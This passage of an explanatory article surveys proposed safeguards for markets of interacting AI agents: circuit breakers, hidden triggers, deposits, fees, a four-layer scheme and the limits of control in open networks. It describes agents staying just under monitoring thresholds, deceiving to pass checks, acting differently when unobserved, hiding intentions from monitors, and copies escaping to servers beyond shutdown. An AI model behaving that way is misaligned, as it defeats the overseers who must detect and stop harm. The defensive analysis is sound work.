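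Sensitive breakers interrupt a lot of harmless work. If a company monitors 100 groups and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, it will wrongly halt an average of one group a day. Less sensitive breakers make it easier for agents to learn the threshold and stay just below it. Tomašev's team therefore wants the triggers to change and stay hidden from the agents, as in a financial audit. Secrecy can backfire, though, because agents may use deception to get past checks they only imagine, as the OpenAI agents apparently did.

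A company can also test whether its agents behave differently when they think nobody is watching. Reid and colleagues recommend giving an agent the same task several times and changing only what its instructions say about monitoring. They also advise developers to keep the monitors' scores out of training, because an agent rewarded for low suspicion scores may learn to hide its intentions.

### Four layers around a market of agents

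Tomašev and colleagues combine many of these measures in a four-layer scheme for agents that have different owners and trade with each other. They hope that one layer will catch what another misses.

| Layer | Main measures | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | A sandbox (closed environment) with guarded entrances and exits, fees, deposits, permanent records, circuit breakers | Every exit that makes the market useful is also a possible route for harm |
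| Safety of each agent | Tests against attack, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for each agent | Safe agents can still form an unsafe group |
| Monitoring of the whole | Live risk indicators, trained overseers, practice attacks, tools for tracing failures | Agents may act faster than people can check |
| Outside regulation | Liability, safety standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | Someone could take over the central institutions and disable the safeguards |

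Agents in the sandbox would get outside information through approved gateways, and people would check payments, messages and code before they affected the outside world. Sealing the sandbox completely would be safer, but a market that cannot affect anything outside has little economic value. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and warn that a very capable group could overwhelm the people doing these checks.

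The market rules are meant to make safe behaviour profitable. Without them, careful agents may lose customers, because safety checks take time and computing power. One remedy is to certify safe agents so that buyers will pay more for them, but this works only if the certificate reliably separates safe agents from unsafe ones.

A second proposal is a deposit that an agent loses if it behaves maliciously or negligently. Suppose a fraud would earn £1,000 and the overseers catch one fraud in ten. The deposit would have to exceed £10,000 for fraud to lose money on average, and a small honest business might not be able to afford that. Like other soft limits, the deposit fails whenever the gain is larger than the designers expected.

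Fees could discourage agents from filling shared databases with worthless text. In one example, an agent pays a high fee to add information that is 95% the same as existing entries. However, two agents that independently confirm a fact will also produce nearly identical entries, so the fee could penalise useful checks. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes desirable and that the fee would have to depend on the kind of problem.

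The outermost layer would come from courts, insurers and governments. The law could hold a group of agents liable as a single body, as it does with a firm, so no one would have to find the one agent at fault. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Regulators could watch for groups that gather too much computing power, including any whose agents might together amount to a general intelligence.

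Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, and they say many of the measures still need development. They recommend starting with prototypes for narrow uses. The four layers would also give much less protection than they appear to if the same trick defeats several of them. The scheme uses AI judges to decide whether agents have kept their contracts and AI systems to help human overseers, so models that share a blind spot could weaken two layers at once.

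### When nobody runs the whole network

Many of these measures assume that somebody has authority over every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish groups under one organisation, groups whose owners have agreed on common rules, and open networks with no common authority.

| Measure | One organisation | Several owners with agreed rules | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms for messages | The organisation imposes them | Members agree on them but may interpret a field differently | They bind only agents that adopt them |
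| Identities and records | Every agent has a number and a responsible owner | Members sign and share their records | No authority can identify everyone |
| Testing the whole group | Possible before release | Members can hold joint tests | Nobody knows in advance who will take part |
| Shutdown and limits on copying | One owner can enforce them | The shared platform can suspend members | Each owner can reach only its own agents |

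Agreed rules can preserve a fair amount of control. For instance, if two companies use "deadline" to mean different things on the same form, they can settle its meaning in their contract. They can also add a waiting period before a deal takes effect, so that people have time to cancel it. Voluntary restraint is weaker, because a company whose agents use a shared resource sparingly may lose it to other companies. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues that Reid's team cites, language models with neutral instructions usually used up a shared resource quickly, although they could have made it last.

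Reputation systems fail early in an open network because one owner can register many agents and have them praise each other, making a dishonest agent look popular. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 human owners. An agent that cheats can also come back under another name. Tying every identity to a verified person or company would make both much harder. The technical standards for doing so exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues such identities to agents.

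Shutdown fails for a similar reason. A company can stop its own agents, but not copies that have moved to servers it does not control, and no one has the authority to halt those copies everywhere. Monitoring has the same gap, because no platform can monitor all the traffic. Limits on replication still help before copies escape, since the company can restrict how much its agents spend, how many run, and whether they use a model that can spread by itself.

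An organisation can stay out of open networks, or send in only narrow agents that treat everyone they meet as untrustworthy. Such agents are less flexible and will turn away some honest customers. An organisation may be in an open network without realising it, for instance when a customer's own agent queries a bill. The company's billing agent should then accept the query only through a form, treat any attached text as information and never as instructions, and leave refunds above £50 to a person.
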